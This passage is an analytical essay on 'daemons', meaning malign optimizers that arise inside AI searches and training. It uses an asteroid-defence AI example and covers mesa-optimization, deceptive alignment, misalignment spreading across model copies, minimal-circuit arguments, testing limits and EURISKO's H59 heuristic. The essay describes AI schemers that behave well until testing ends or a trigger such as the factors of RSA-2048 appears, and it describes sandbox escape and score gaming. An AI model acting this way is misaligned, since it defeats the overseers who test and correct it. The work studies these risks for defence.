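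Under those conditions, efficient agents would drift towards the values of efficient daemons. Christiano describes the result as a "grand bargain" among those values, and human values would not have a large share in it. An agent's values might keep shifting at first, but he expects the agent to eventually pursue a stable compromise. He compares this to someone who keeps changing plans because immediate rewards seem attractive, but settles on a consistent plan after reflection.

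Humans could not prevent this directly. Christiano thought they might be able to trade, by agreeing among themselves to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent only after confirming that its daemons' values would lead it to give humans enough in return. He called this kind of arrangement "radically confusing" and thought humans were unlikely to work it out.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

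The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Christiano concluded that the thesis is probably false if daemons produce daemons of their own without end and defending against them becomes increasingly burdensome. He thought this was the most likely way for the thesis to fail. He recalled giving the thesis by far the lowest probability of anyone who answered an Arbital poll a few years earlier.

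Christiano's scenario is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Arbital states it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says only that at least one possible agent exists for a given goal, and an aligned agent with resource-intensive defences would still be a possible agent. The thesis does not require every design to suit every goal. For instance, the design known as AIXI-tl can care only about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to make it care about producing diamonds. Christiano's scenario does threaten the stronger claim that human values are no harder to pursue efficiently than any others.

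*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant agent devoted to paperclips is logically possible but denies that realistic competition would be likely to produce one. Such an agent would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that made it more capable but less devoted. The essay argues that the agent could lose to rivals that value intelligence and power for their own sake, and that those rivals need not be any kinder to humans.

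The immune system Taylor describes is one of the burdens of keeping a goal fixed, so her argument gives the essay some support. But the essay describes competition between whole agents and doesn't measure how large the disadvantage would be. A reader also doubted that competition must favour intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it. Where copying is easy, competition might favour huge numbers of simple agents that change quickly and copy useful mechanisms from each other. Daemons inside an AI could win in the same way, by spreading faster than its defences can remove them.

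The essay's "real crux" is the possibility that an agent defeats all its rivals once and then keeps its original goal. The essay replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. This work takes effort, but an agent without rivals can tolerate being inefficient. With no competitor waiting to replace it, the asteroid AI could use 2.6 times as much computing power on each task and still protect the Earth, provided it had enough computers and could reach each launch decision in time.

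Christiano was fairly optimistic about the overhead. Even if it grows with the logarithm of a task's complexity, as it roughly does when the extras add together, he thought it quite unlikely to grow steeply enough to cause an unrecoverable problem "for us today". He agreed with Taylor that this growth would still rule out any proof that a defended agent stays efficient however large its tasks become.

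## How daemons at runtime differ from mesa-optimizers made in training

Taylor and Christiano discussed agents that create their own subagents. In training, a mechanical procedure searches, and the result is the AI itself. Some conclusions about training also apply to a finished AI's searches, but an aligned superintelligence looking for a controller has options that a training algorithm lacks.

### How training can produce an optimizer

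For Hubinger and colleagues, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which scores a neural network on a base objective. The trained network may be a collection of rules of thumb or a mesa-optimizer, which ranks options by a mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever goal produced good scores in training. Once training ends, the mesa-optimizer's behaviour depends only on the mesa-objective.

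Mesa-optimization creates two alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a small agent inside it. If its goal is wrong, the AI is misaligned. A daemon at runtime, by contrast, can be one component of an AI that is otherwise aligned.

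Training is more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer for some tasks than for others. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model gains nothing by searching. Chess has too many positions for a few rules to be enough, and the best chess programs of 2019 had search built in. Hubinger and colleagues think a network that learned to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn some form of search itself.

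They use a toy model to show how the optimizing might divide between training and the finished model. Suppose training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of possible policies, or rules for choosing actions. The model will face N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a model that can do x bits of optimizing for itself. Training has to spread the remaining bits over all N situations, but the model can apply its full x bits to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is:

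(P − f(x))/N + x

Training favours the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, which raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 kinds, it is best to put all of P into the trained model's own search, which raises the total from 10 bits to 100. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical model makes many questionable assumptions, but it gives a clear reason for varied tasks to favour learned search. An AI that has to deal with asteroids and governments for centuries would probably do much of its optimizing at runtime.

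Other conditions also favour mesa-optimizers:

- **Short descriptions.** A method for solving any maze can take less space to describe than the list of turns through one long maze, so a preference for simple models can produce a general maze-solver even if training uses only one maze.
- **People in the data.** A model that can reason about how people plan may reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.
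- **Memory.** A model that can save its intermediate results has more time to complete a search.
- **A gradual path.** Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can find a mesa-optimizer only if partly built versions also score well.

The last condition protects training more than it protects the asteroid AI, because a search that writes and tests whole programs can find a complete planner without passing through half-built ones.

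### Training and runtime compared

The table compares training by gradient descent with the asteroid AI's search for a controller or a plan.

| | Training | The AI's own search | Effect on the runtime case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | A fixed procedure that doesn't understand its results | A superintelligence that can study them | Safer |
| Objective | A few objectives that people choose | A new objective for each task, written by the AI | Safer if the AI writes it well, but harder for people to check |
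| Testing | A very large number of trials and corrections | Simulations, then perhaps a single real use | More dangerous |
| Persistence | As long as people use the model | From a fraction of a second to decades | Safer if the AI deletes the candidate |
| Observers | Developers and outside testers | Mostly the AI | Safer while the AI is alert, but with less backup |

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of what gradient descent can miss, in which a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds. One agent wants to press the button and another wants the lamp on, but both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but a procedure that selects agents by their behaviour can't use this to tell the two apart.

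This ambiguity makes it hard to predict a trained AI's motives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes predictions that powerful AIs will pursue reward, follow a mixture of learned patterns or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. These predictions all have the same justification, that an AI with such motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning (training by reward) favours.

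The asteroid AI could study the code of two controllers with identical records and perhaps find that they had different goals. Hubinger and colleagues considered a base optimizer that could reason about a model's internal workings or prove things about them, but thought this was out of reach in 2019. They also warned that such an optimizer might have to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them. If people had to train the optimizer first, the same problem could arise in that training. An aligned superintelligence would already have been trained safely, but it would still have to be better at finding problems than each candidate was at hiding them.

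People can spend months discussing a training objective, but nobody could review every objective that the asteroid AI writes. The AI can tailor each one to the task and correct any mistakes it finds. However, every new objective is another chance to leave something out, such as the possibility that an asteroid is a loose pile of rubble.

The shortage of real tests makes deception easier. Hubinger and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective only to protect a different goal. They say this requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, understand what its training selects for, and expect the threat of correction to end.

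In one example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It plays five rounds, and training can change its goal only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the remaining three.

A scheming controller could benefit from waiting even if it expected only one real flight, because success in a simulation would not advance a real-world goal. The condition that the threat must end is also easier to meet at runtime. Hubinger and colleagues note that if the only threat to an optimizer is not being selected, the threat ends once it is selected. The AI can restore some of that threat by continuing to monitor its controllers and replacing any that behave suspiciously.

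Some candidates might pass every test because they are mistaken about the world. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Similarly, new knowledge about asteroids could change what a controller does, so the AI should repeat its tests whenever it updates the controller.

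If the AI deletes a candidate after one question, the candidate cannot act later. This protection disappears if the AI installs a controller for 20 years or builds a telescope that a deleted candidate designed. Because memory makes learned search easier, the AI could also erase a controller's memory between flights, though the controller could not then learn from them.

Developers can question a new model and ask outsiders to test it before release. They could not examine every controller in a search over trillions, so the AI running the search might be the only one to notice a daemon. It would be highly capable and have good reason to look, and it could cut off a controller's access to the interceptors. But if it missed the daemon, people might learn of the problem only from the damage. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the real concern is an action so bad that no feedback can correct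 it. The AI could replace a controller that missed a small rock, but it might not have time to correct one that had pushed a large asteroid towards the Earth.

### Why an aligned AI can still find a daemon

Suppose developers solve both outer and inner alignment, so that the asteroid AI has exactly the goal people want. The same two kinds of mismatch can reappear when it searches for a controller. The outer objective it writes for the search may not match its own goal, and the controller it finds may have a goal that doesn't match that objective. An aligned AI can still choose a misaligned controller, because its own alignment doesn't tell it which candidates to reject.

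Continuing to train the AI on new data after release, known as online learning, would not completely solve this. Hubinger explained that the model still has to handle each new case before training can correct its response. If the new case is a search that returns a capable schemer, the AI has to recognize the danger before it uses the result.

One proposed defence against mesa-optimizers could move the problem from training to runtime. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a model a built-in search to make training less likely to create one. Programmers can then also specify the search's objective or train a model of it directly. But if the built-in search covers programs or ambitious plans, it is an outer search that could find a daemon.

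An aligned searcher still has a major advantage over gradient descent. If a small change makes a model both more malign and higher-scoring, gradient descent has no separate mechanism for avoiding it. An aligned AI can treat a controller's score as evidence of how well it will protect the Earth, and reject the controller if other evidence looks bad. It can also choose a slightly worse controller that it understands, search less intensively, or ask people whether they would accept a less accurate defence.

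This advantage depends on the AI's judgement as well as its goals. An AI could sincerely want to protect the Earth and still be overconfident about its ability to detect schemers. Its training might not have corrected that overconfidence, especially if the training never included a search powerful enough to find a schemer.

### Selection and control

When the AI examines a candidate's code, it could look for a search procedure, since optimizers search by definition. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski warns that a system can steer towards an outcome without searching. He divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process tries out or evaluates many possibilities and chooses one. A control process acts in the world and follows only one path, so each action affects what it can do next.

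Gradient descent is a selection process, and so is the asteroid AI's search for a controller. The asteroid defence as a whole is a control process, because there is only one Earth and a bad interception can't be undone. Some controllers, such as heat-seeking missiles, may steer by fixed formulas, while others, such as chess programs, choose their moves by searching many possible continuations. Demski thinks the best way currently known to build a powerful controller is to put a selection process inside it.

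He also points out that a controller's internal search can only be as good as its model of the world. A controller may find the best manoeuvre according to its model and still break a rubble pile into dangerous pieces. For the asteroid AI, this is another reason to check a controller's model of asteroids as well as its planning.

Demski connects the two types of optimization to the two types of daemon. A downstream daemon is more likely to plan explicitly, and therefore to search. An upstream daemon could also plan, but it might be more like a thermostat, with fixed responses that happen to steer towards the wrong result. A thermostat-like daemon falls outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but it could still cause serious harm.

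*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) argues for a broader definition of a mesa-optimizer. It distinguishes mesa-searchers, which search internally, from mesa-controllers, a wider group that includes any effective strategy for steering towards an objective. It considers a controller that doesn't search as concerning as an equally effective searcher. The boundary between search and other strategies is also unclear, since strategies range from trying every possibility, through methods such as calculus that find an answer directly, to looking up a stored answer.

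Ngo objected that this definition would include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by adding that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic, though he wasn't sure how to define this. A system whose goals concern only its current answer might be misaligned without systematically steering the world in any direction.

Demski also gives a reason to worry less about systems without an explicit goal. One learned behaviour might be harmful in a new situation, but there is little reason to expect the system's other behaviours to push towards the same result. For instance, a controller with a faulty table of manoeuvres might break up rubble piles without trying to prevent its own replacement. The asteroid AI should still test controllers that contain no search, but those that represent a goal and plan to achieve it are the most likely to resist its tests.

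### Optimization learned in context

In-context learning is an intermediate case between training and an outer search at runtime. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines it as learning from examples in a model's input without any change to the model's parameters. Training creates this ability, but what the model learns depends on the examples it receives at runtime.

For example, the asteroid AI could show a trained model 200 pairs of asteroid sizes and deflections and have it predict the next deflection. The model might internally adjust a formula until it fits the examples. This would be optimization, but its objective could be just to fit the data, with no goal about real asteroids.

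The clearest link to mesa-optimization comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They hypothesized that transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, perform well because their architecture favours mesa-optimization during the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. *Context Collapse* describes work from the same year in which transformers trained on regression tasks, such as fitting a line to data, approximated gradient descent and could also learn more advanced methods that corrected for curvature.

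Researchers have since built on this idea but disagree about how widely it applies. *MesaNet* (2025) presents a network designed for "locally optimal test-time training", which means it learns as it processes its input. It had the best or second-best average score at every model size tested on recalling information from the context. This is evidence that built-in optimization can be useful, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces optimization that nobody designed.

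*When Context Sticks* (2026) treats a transformer as a learned optimizer that updates its hypothesis with every new token (a small piece of text). It studies how well this process works when the examples in the context suddenly change. It also describes theoretical results showing that a single transformer can use different learning methods depending on the data in its prompt.

The same behaviour can also be explained in Bayesian terms, with the model inferring which kind of task it faces or averaging the predictions of several hypotheses that fit the examples. Another account attributes some in-context learning to a few of the network's components, which carry a compact representation of the task. On either account, a model might do well at a task that looks new by matching it to one learned in training.

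None of these findings shows a model acquiring a hostile goal from its context. They do weaken the assumption that a model can't change what it optimizes once its parameters are fixed. The asteroid AI could limit this risk by clearing the context after each forecast, but it would lose that protection if it saved the model's conclusions and gave them to other models.

### Goals that change after release

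Shared context could also spread a bad goal through a group of AIs. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with mostly benign motives could develop dangerous ones during deployment. It describes this as the most likely near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile, though still quite unlikely with current systems.

The argument begins with a rare change in one copy of a model, perhaps when it receives an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release might never trigger the change. If the copy acquires a long-term goal, it has a reason to pass that goal on so that other copies will help it. It could do this through shared files or messages, but the goal could also spread without a deliberate plan. Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

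Such an AI would not need to deceive its developers throughout training, so Redwood Research thinks this could happen at a lower level of ability than deceptive alignment would. The argument doesn't require an outer search to find a new optimizer, so many cases would not involve daemons. The argument is still relevant to the asteroid AI because successful training would not guarantee that all its copies kept the same goal.

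Anthropic addressed the danger in its risk report on its model Claude Mythos, arguing that Mythos was not careful or strategic enough to carry out a long plan to spread misalignment without someone noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects this argument to stop holding soon as models improve.

A company might point out that its earlier models never spread bad goals. Redwood Research considers this reasonable evidence if the next model and its uses are similar, but weaker evidence if the next model is better at planning and hiding. One could also argue that a bad goal is unlikely to arise by accident just when the AI could spread it unnoticed. Redwood Research responds that an AI might wait for a good opportunity to spread its goal, so attempts could be concentrated at the most dangerous times.

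Redwood Research recommends that companies assess whether a model's motives will remain stable throughout its use. For the asteroid AI, Dai's 2003 proposal to keep memes out of the channels between internal agents would also help. Copies that track asteroids could exchange positions and speeds in a fixed numerical format, which would leave little room for a new goal. Copies that discuss how a government might react would need a much richer language, which would be harder to keep free of harmful goals.

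## Whether short or fast programs can be trusted to contain no daemon

A fixed message format can limit what copies of the asteroid AI pass to each other, but it doesn't stop the AI's own search from returning a scheming controller. Such a daemon has to carry a goal, a planner and some reasoning about its situation, which seems to take extra code and computing time. If it always did, the AI could keep the shortest or fastest of the controllers with the best test scores. This would lower p/q, the ratio of a malign candidate's chance of passing to a benign one's.

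### Why length doesn't settle it

A candidate program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. A daemon's extra parts would add to that length, which is one reason to hope that short programs contain no daemon. Demski mentions another reason in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, which is that Occam's razor favours simple explanations, so short programs that fit the data should describe the world well.

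Demski doubts that the extra parts always make a program longer. A benign program that forecasts governments already needs a description of planning, and a malign one can reuse it. The same can be true of the parts needed to reason about the test. A system that predicts all kinds of text has to model a world that contains computers, tests and the people who run them, so describing its own situation adds little length. Demski asks whether some tasks are so much simpler than the whole world that a short program for them could not be deceptive. Steering an interceptor towards a lump of rock might be one, since modelling orbits and thrusters doesn't require a description of planning. Steering it along a route that won't alarm any government probably isn't, because the program would have to predict how governments react.

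Demski raises the possibility that, even on a simple task, a short insertion might turn any benign program into a malign one. Suppose the shortest benign controller is a million bits long, and adding 500 bits would make it malign. A search that returned the shortest controller would return the original rather than the altered copy. But a practical search can't establish which controller is the shortest, so it has to accept one that is short enough. If it accepts controllers up to 1% longer than the shortest, they can contain 10,000 extra bits, enough for 20 such insertions.

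Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) goes further and argues that a preference for short programs could favour daemons. A program that tries every sequence of thruster commands and keeps the best one can be short, provided there is no limit on its running time. The goal of the search can be short too. "Make the number in this memory cell as large as possible" is much easier to write down than "protect the Earth from asteroids". Most short goals are wrong, and many optimizers with wrong goals would have a reason to do well in the tests. On a hard enough task, the shortest program that succeeds is therefore likely to be misaligned. Hubinger cautions that the argument doesn't carry over directly to real machine learning systems.

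### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

Preferring fast programs looks like better protection than preferring short ones, because the optimizers in that argument are short but may be extremely slow. A deceptive controller also has to keep spending time checking whether the tests are over, which an honest one doesn't.

Christiano made the idea more precise in *Open question* by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to a given accuracy, can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which typically turns one or two bits into one. Signals pass through the circuit once, without loops, so the number of gates measures how much computation it does.

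He suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't contain a daemon, because replacing the daemon's reasoning about whether to predict well with a built-in "yes" would save gates. A proof would have to show how to turn any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one that solves the same problem.

The obstacle is that the parts of a daemon may be impossible to separate. In the extreme case, the circuit is obfuscated: cryptography has scrambled its workings without changing its outputs, so no efficient procedure can find the reasoning to cut out. A reader objected that the proof only needs a smaller circuit to exist, not a quick way to find it. That is right, but obfuscation still rules out the most natural kind of proof. The objection also does little to help the asteroid AI, which would need the smaller circuit itself.

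The argument covers only downstream daemons, because only they reason their way to good behaviour. Dai's point about evolution also applies to small circuits, since a circuit that had to match humans at passing on their genes would need fewer gates if it aimed directly at food and friends.

A controller that seeks the hardest collision needs fewer gates than one that calculates where the fragments will be in a century. A preference for small circuits could therefore encourage upstream daemons, the kind Christiano considered easier to deal with.

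### A small circuit that searches for programs

Hubinger's counterexample concerns tasks that a circuit solves by learning. It has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks that the smallest circuit handles by searching for a good policy and then running it. They might all have the form "classify this image using these training examples".
2. Suppose that on one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive policy. This could happen if the circuit searches for short programs and the short programs that do well on that task are deceptive.
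3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random.
4. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average is therefore the same circuit as before.
5. When the random choice falls on the bad task, this circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it.

The circuit has no bad goal, and Hubinger says that in a sense it is trying to do the right thing. But the fastest search doesn't return the fastest policies. The pressure to be small acts on the circuit that does the searching, not on the policies it finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". In the asteroid defence, the smallest controller able to handle thousands of types of asteroid might search for a new steering program whenever it encountered a new type. The AI's preference for small controllers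 would not apply to those programs.

A circuit could store the answers instead of learning them, and Hubinger expects it to do so when there are only a few tasks. But a table of answers grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If the algorithm took ten million gates and each stored answer took 1,000, learning would take fewer gates for more than 10,000 tasks.

A reader still doubted that the smallest circuit would learn. The reader argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a direct program might be faster if someone could find one. The smallest circuit could identify the task and apply rules made for it. Hubinger responded with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. He thought that if the set of functions were large enough, it would be hard to beat a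 method that starts somewhere and repeatedly moves downhill. The reader agreed that a giant lookup table would do worse than this method, but still expected good direct rules to beat learning.

Another reader noticed that the proof doesn't use any facts about deception, so it would work just as well for any other property of a policy, such as firing the thrusters exactly seven times. The proof shows that if a minimal circuit is deceptive on one task in a set, then some single task also has a deceptive minimal circuit. The argument therefore depends on whether such a set exists, and Hubinger gives reasons to expect one but no example.

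A 2021 commenter on *Open question* found the counterexample reasonably convincing but asked whether the search for small circuits really caused the problem. If the outer search is safe and only the inner one is unsafe, the same precautions could apply to both. A person judging forecasts could prefer those that came from a safe inner search, which would give the system a reason to use safe searches throughout. The commenter was unsure whether any speed-based method could work at both levels. The asteroid AI could take a cruder precaution by rejecting every controller that writes and runs new programs, but it might lose its best controllers for unfamiliar asteroids.

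### Opponents inside the problem

Kosoy's counterexample begins with a player who plays a series of games against an opponent and trains a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. The circuit has to contain a model of an adversary, but this alone proves little, since the player trained it to predict one.

Kosoy therefore adds that the later games differ from the training games and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent simulates a different agent and plays that agent's moves. The simulated agent looks for a strategy to which the best reply leaves the player as exposed as possible to a counter-attack. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains this simulated agent. The player wins in training, then loses the later games because the circuit's predictions are misleading.

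Rock-paper-scissors is a simplified example of the trap. If the opponent plays rock throughout training, the circuit learns to predict rock and the player wins with paper. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the circuit still predicts rock, so the player keeps choosing paper and loses.

In another reader's example, saving gates gives the agent its opportunity. A circuit has to predict what Christiano would say after thinking about a question for n steps, for any n up to some maximum. An obvious design simulates him one step at a time and uses a selector to pick his answer at step n. A smaller circuit drops the selector and always gives his answer at the last step. This works in training if Christiano resolves never to change his answer after step n on any question that might be a training question. On other questions, the simulated Christiano can use the extra steps however he likes.

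Both examples put an agent into the problem from the start. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude such problems by assuming a "generic" problem. Such a theorem might give the asteroid AI some protection when it searches for a controller to steer towards rocks, but not when it forecasts governments. Demski thinks neither Hubinger's counterexample nor Kosoy's necessarily settles the question, since someone could choose different assumptions or definitions.

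### Putting a price on time

Even a strong preference for speed can favor a program that calculates its answers over a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input. Demski points out that these tables are enormous. A table for 100-bit inputs needs 2^100 entries, or about 1.3 × 10^30, while a program that takes a million steps to calculate each answer can run on a circuit of roughly a million squared, or 10^12, gates. The smallest circuit would therefore calculate its answers. Many standard AI methods exist to get useful results without trying exponentially many possibilities, so minimal circuits could still do sophisticated planning.

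A search can set a stricter limit by scoring programs on both length and time. If a program is L bits long and runs for t steps, its penalty is:

L + f(t)

The search selects the program with the lowest total penalty, which is its length in bits plus f(t), where t is its running time. Levin complexity uses f(t) = log₂ t, so doubling the running time adds as much to the penalty as one more bit of code. The choice of f determines how much calculation is worthwhile. Suppose a controller needs n bits of information, such as a list of thruster settings. Storing them adds n to the penalty, while calculating them adds f(t) and a little code. Ignoring that code, calculating them gives a lower penalty when f(t) is less than n.

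| Time penalty f(t) | Maximum steps worth taking for 100 bits | For 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ t | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 | 2^1,000, about 10^301 |
| Cube root of t | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Square root of t | 10,000 | 1 million |
| t | 100 | 1,000 |

A square-root penalty allows only n² steps, so it appears to exclude dangerous planning if planning becomes dangerous only when the number of steps grows with the cube of n. However, the penalty also excludes harmless calculations that take as long. An accurate orbit might be worth a million steps to the asteroid AI even if it yields only 100 bits.

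Demski has two reasons to doubt that a lower ceiling on computation would exclude daemons. One is that human-like intelligence may fit under any ceiling that permits long outputs. A brain can do at most about the same amount of processing for each thing a person says or does, so its total work grows only in proportion to its output. Any program's work must grow at least that fast as its output gets longer. A strict enough limit on the steps per output could exclude something as complex as a brain, but it would also exclude honest controllers that use as much computation.

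He also argues that the ceiling may only delay the harm. Suppose a controller could seize the other interceptors by working out a password from its hash, which would take 10^15 steps. The penalty leaves it only 1,000 spare steps for each steering command, but at 1,000 commands a second it can still finish in about 32 years, well within a defence that lasts for centuries. A preference for speed favours programs that stop early, but the AI can't use a controller that shuts down after a week.

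This kind of delay depends on memory. If the AI erases the controller's memory after each flight, the controller has to start the calculation again. Demski's argument is therefore strongest for systems that must keep running and retain their memory, such as the air traffic control system in his example.

Some people think time limits could make daemons more likely. A program with little time has to be selective about what it computes, and having goals helps it choose, whereas a plain simulation of physics computes everything. Demski thinks nobody has enough information to say which effect is stronger.

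### How long a test would have to run

If neither length nor speed excludes daemons, the AI might test its controllers for longer. The Busy Beaver function describes a limit on such testing. For each program size, it gives the longest time that any program of that size can run before stopping, excluding programs that never stop. Suppose a tester wants a program that only ever prints 1. If printing a 0 counts as stopping, the function also gives the longest time that a bad program can run before printing its first 0.

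bbchallenge's *Instruction-Limited Busy Beaver* lists values for Turing machines, which are very simple model computers, according to their number of instructions. With five instructions, the longest run that eventually stops takes 37 steps. With six it takes 123, and with seven it takes 3,932,963. With eight it takes at least 6.889 × 10^1565. A tester who checked a billion steps a second could be sure about any seven-instruction machine in about four milliseconds. Adding a single instruction would make the wait longer than any physical computer could last.

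These are worst cases, and most machines that stop do so much sooner, but averaging doesn't remove the problem. Even if all but one of the 2^L programs of length L bits revealed themselves immediately, the average wait would be the longest wait divided by 2^L, which still grows faster than any computable function. Choosing fast programs doesn't help either, because a little extra code can make a program wait a very long time between quick steps.

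The asteroid AI needs its controller to behave well only for a limited time. At 1,000 commands a second, 300 years of service is about 10^13 commands, and a superintelligence could perhaps simulate them all beforehand. But one simulation covers only one sequence of sensor readings. If each reading contains just 10 bits, there are 2^100 possible sequences of ten readings.

A daemon can also wait for something that no tester can produce. In the comments on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger describes a model that behaves perfectly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. The model can easily check the factors by multiplying them, but it is extremely hard for testers to find them.

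### Reading and proving

An AI that can read a controller's code doesn't need to produce the factors. Christiano suggested handling such cases by intervening in the model's internal computation. In his example, a model kills everyone if it receives a signed edict from the Pope. A tester can't forge the signature, but if they find the part of the model that checks it, they can make the model proceed as if the check had succeeded and see what it does. This requires understanding the model well enough to find the check, and obfuscation could prevent that.

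A proof would go further by covering every input at once. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains the difference using terms from logic. A Π₁ statement is a claim that something holds in every case, for example that a controller never turns its interceptor towards the Earth. A single bad run refutes it, but no number of good runs proves it. A Σ₁ statement is a claim that something exists, so one example is enough to prove it. "This controller has a safety proof" is a Σ₁ statement, and anyone who has the proof can check it in a finite time.

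Putting the controller in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a monitor, still requires a general claim, because the sandbox works only if every way out passes through the monitor. If the designers can list all the ways out, they can check each one. Otherwise, they are again making a claim about every case. A daemon that uses a row-hammer attack, for example, could get out by a route the designers didn't list.

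Other recent results limit what proofs can achieve. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem that no universal procedure for certifying the behaviour of a highly expressive AGI can simultaneously avoid all mistakes, recognize every safe system and finish in a practical amount of time. In an open-ended world, no algorithm can settle every case, and on finite hardware the calculation can become impractically large.

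Similar problems arise for neural networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. It also cites a 2026 result that the same task is even harder for one class of transformers, where the memory required can grow exponentially. The paper acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to check.

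That exception matters for the asteroid AI, which needs only one good controller with a proof and can reject other safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is about gatekeepers for AI agents, and the limit in its title would still let a gatekeeper certify some safe programs. It cites George Necula's 1997 work on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the user's computer can check. The proof can come from any source, even a daemon, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. The AI could therefore require a proof with every candidate and leave the difficult task of finding it to the search.

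*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also cites a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Its title suggests another restriction, which is to consider only programs certain to stop. If the AI accepts only controllers that finish computing each command within a fixed number of steps, it knows that every calculation will end, but it would still have to establish that the commands are safe.

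Before asking for a proof, the AI has to decide what the proof should show. "Contains no daemon" is too vague, and Demski thinks the same of defining a mesa-optimizer as something that performs an internal search. He recommends definitions broader than the danger itself, so that excluding everything they cover also excludes the danger. The AI could exclude any program that does significant reasoning while in use, perhaps by limiting its running time, or any program that represents goals explicitly. He isn't sure that either definition would cover every dangerous case.

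A proof about a controller also depends on a model of asteroids, interceptors and computer hardware. The AI might prove that no command can push a solid asteroid towards the Earth, then send the controller to an asteroid that is a loose pile of rubble, which the proof doesn't cover. The AI can prove some properties without a model of asteroids, such as that a controller never fires its thrusters for longer than ten seconds. A hypothesis about a government is harder to restrict in this way, because a false forecast can look exactly like a true one until the government acts.

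## What program searches and AI agent systems have shown so far

Most arguments about daemons concern searches far more powerful than any that people have run. But smaller searches over programs go back at least to the early 1980s, and a few of them found programs that undermined the search itself, though most candidates were far too simple to scheme. Judging each case requires knowing what the search covered, how it ranked the candidates, and whether the result had a goal of its own or only exploited the scoring.

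### A rule that took credit for other rules' work

In *EURISKO* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and for new heuristics to guide its own search. It stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, reflecting how useful it had been, and EURISKO preferred those with a higher Worth when other things were equal.

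One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 did this without having a goal, which shows that a very simple program can exploit a score if it can write to the records behind the score. As Lenat describes it, H59 followed one fixed rule and did no searching, so it was not an optimizer and can't have been a daemon. But its high Worth made EURISKO more likely to keep using it, much as the hills in DaemonicSigil's model strengthened themselves.

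Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The asteroid AI would need to protect its controllers' test records in the same way, which would be much harder if some of the controllers could plan.

Another heuristic called for the elimination of all machine-made heuristics. By luck, EURISKO chose that heuristic as one of the first to eliminate.

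EURISKO's best-known success also came from exploiting rules, this time with Lenat's approval. He used it to design a fleet for Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on futuristic ships. EURISKO altered its fleets, tested them in simulated battles and drew new design rules from the results, using 1,300 hours of computing. Lenat reviewed its work about every 12 hours, removed heuristics he considered invalid, and later gave himself 60% of the credit. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament, but EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships and won. The organizers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

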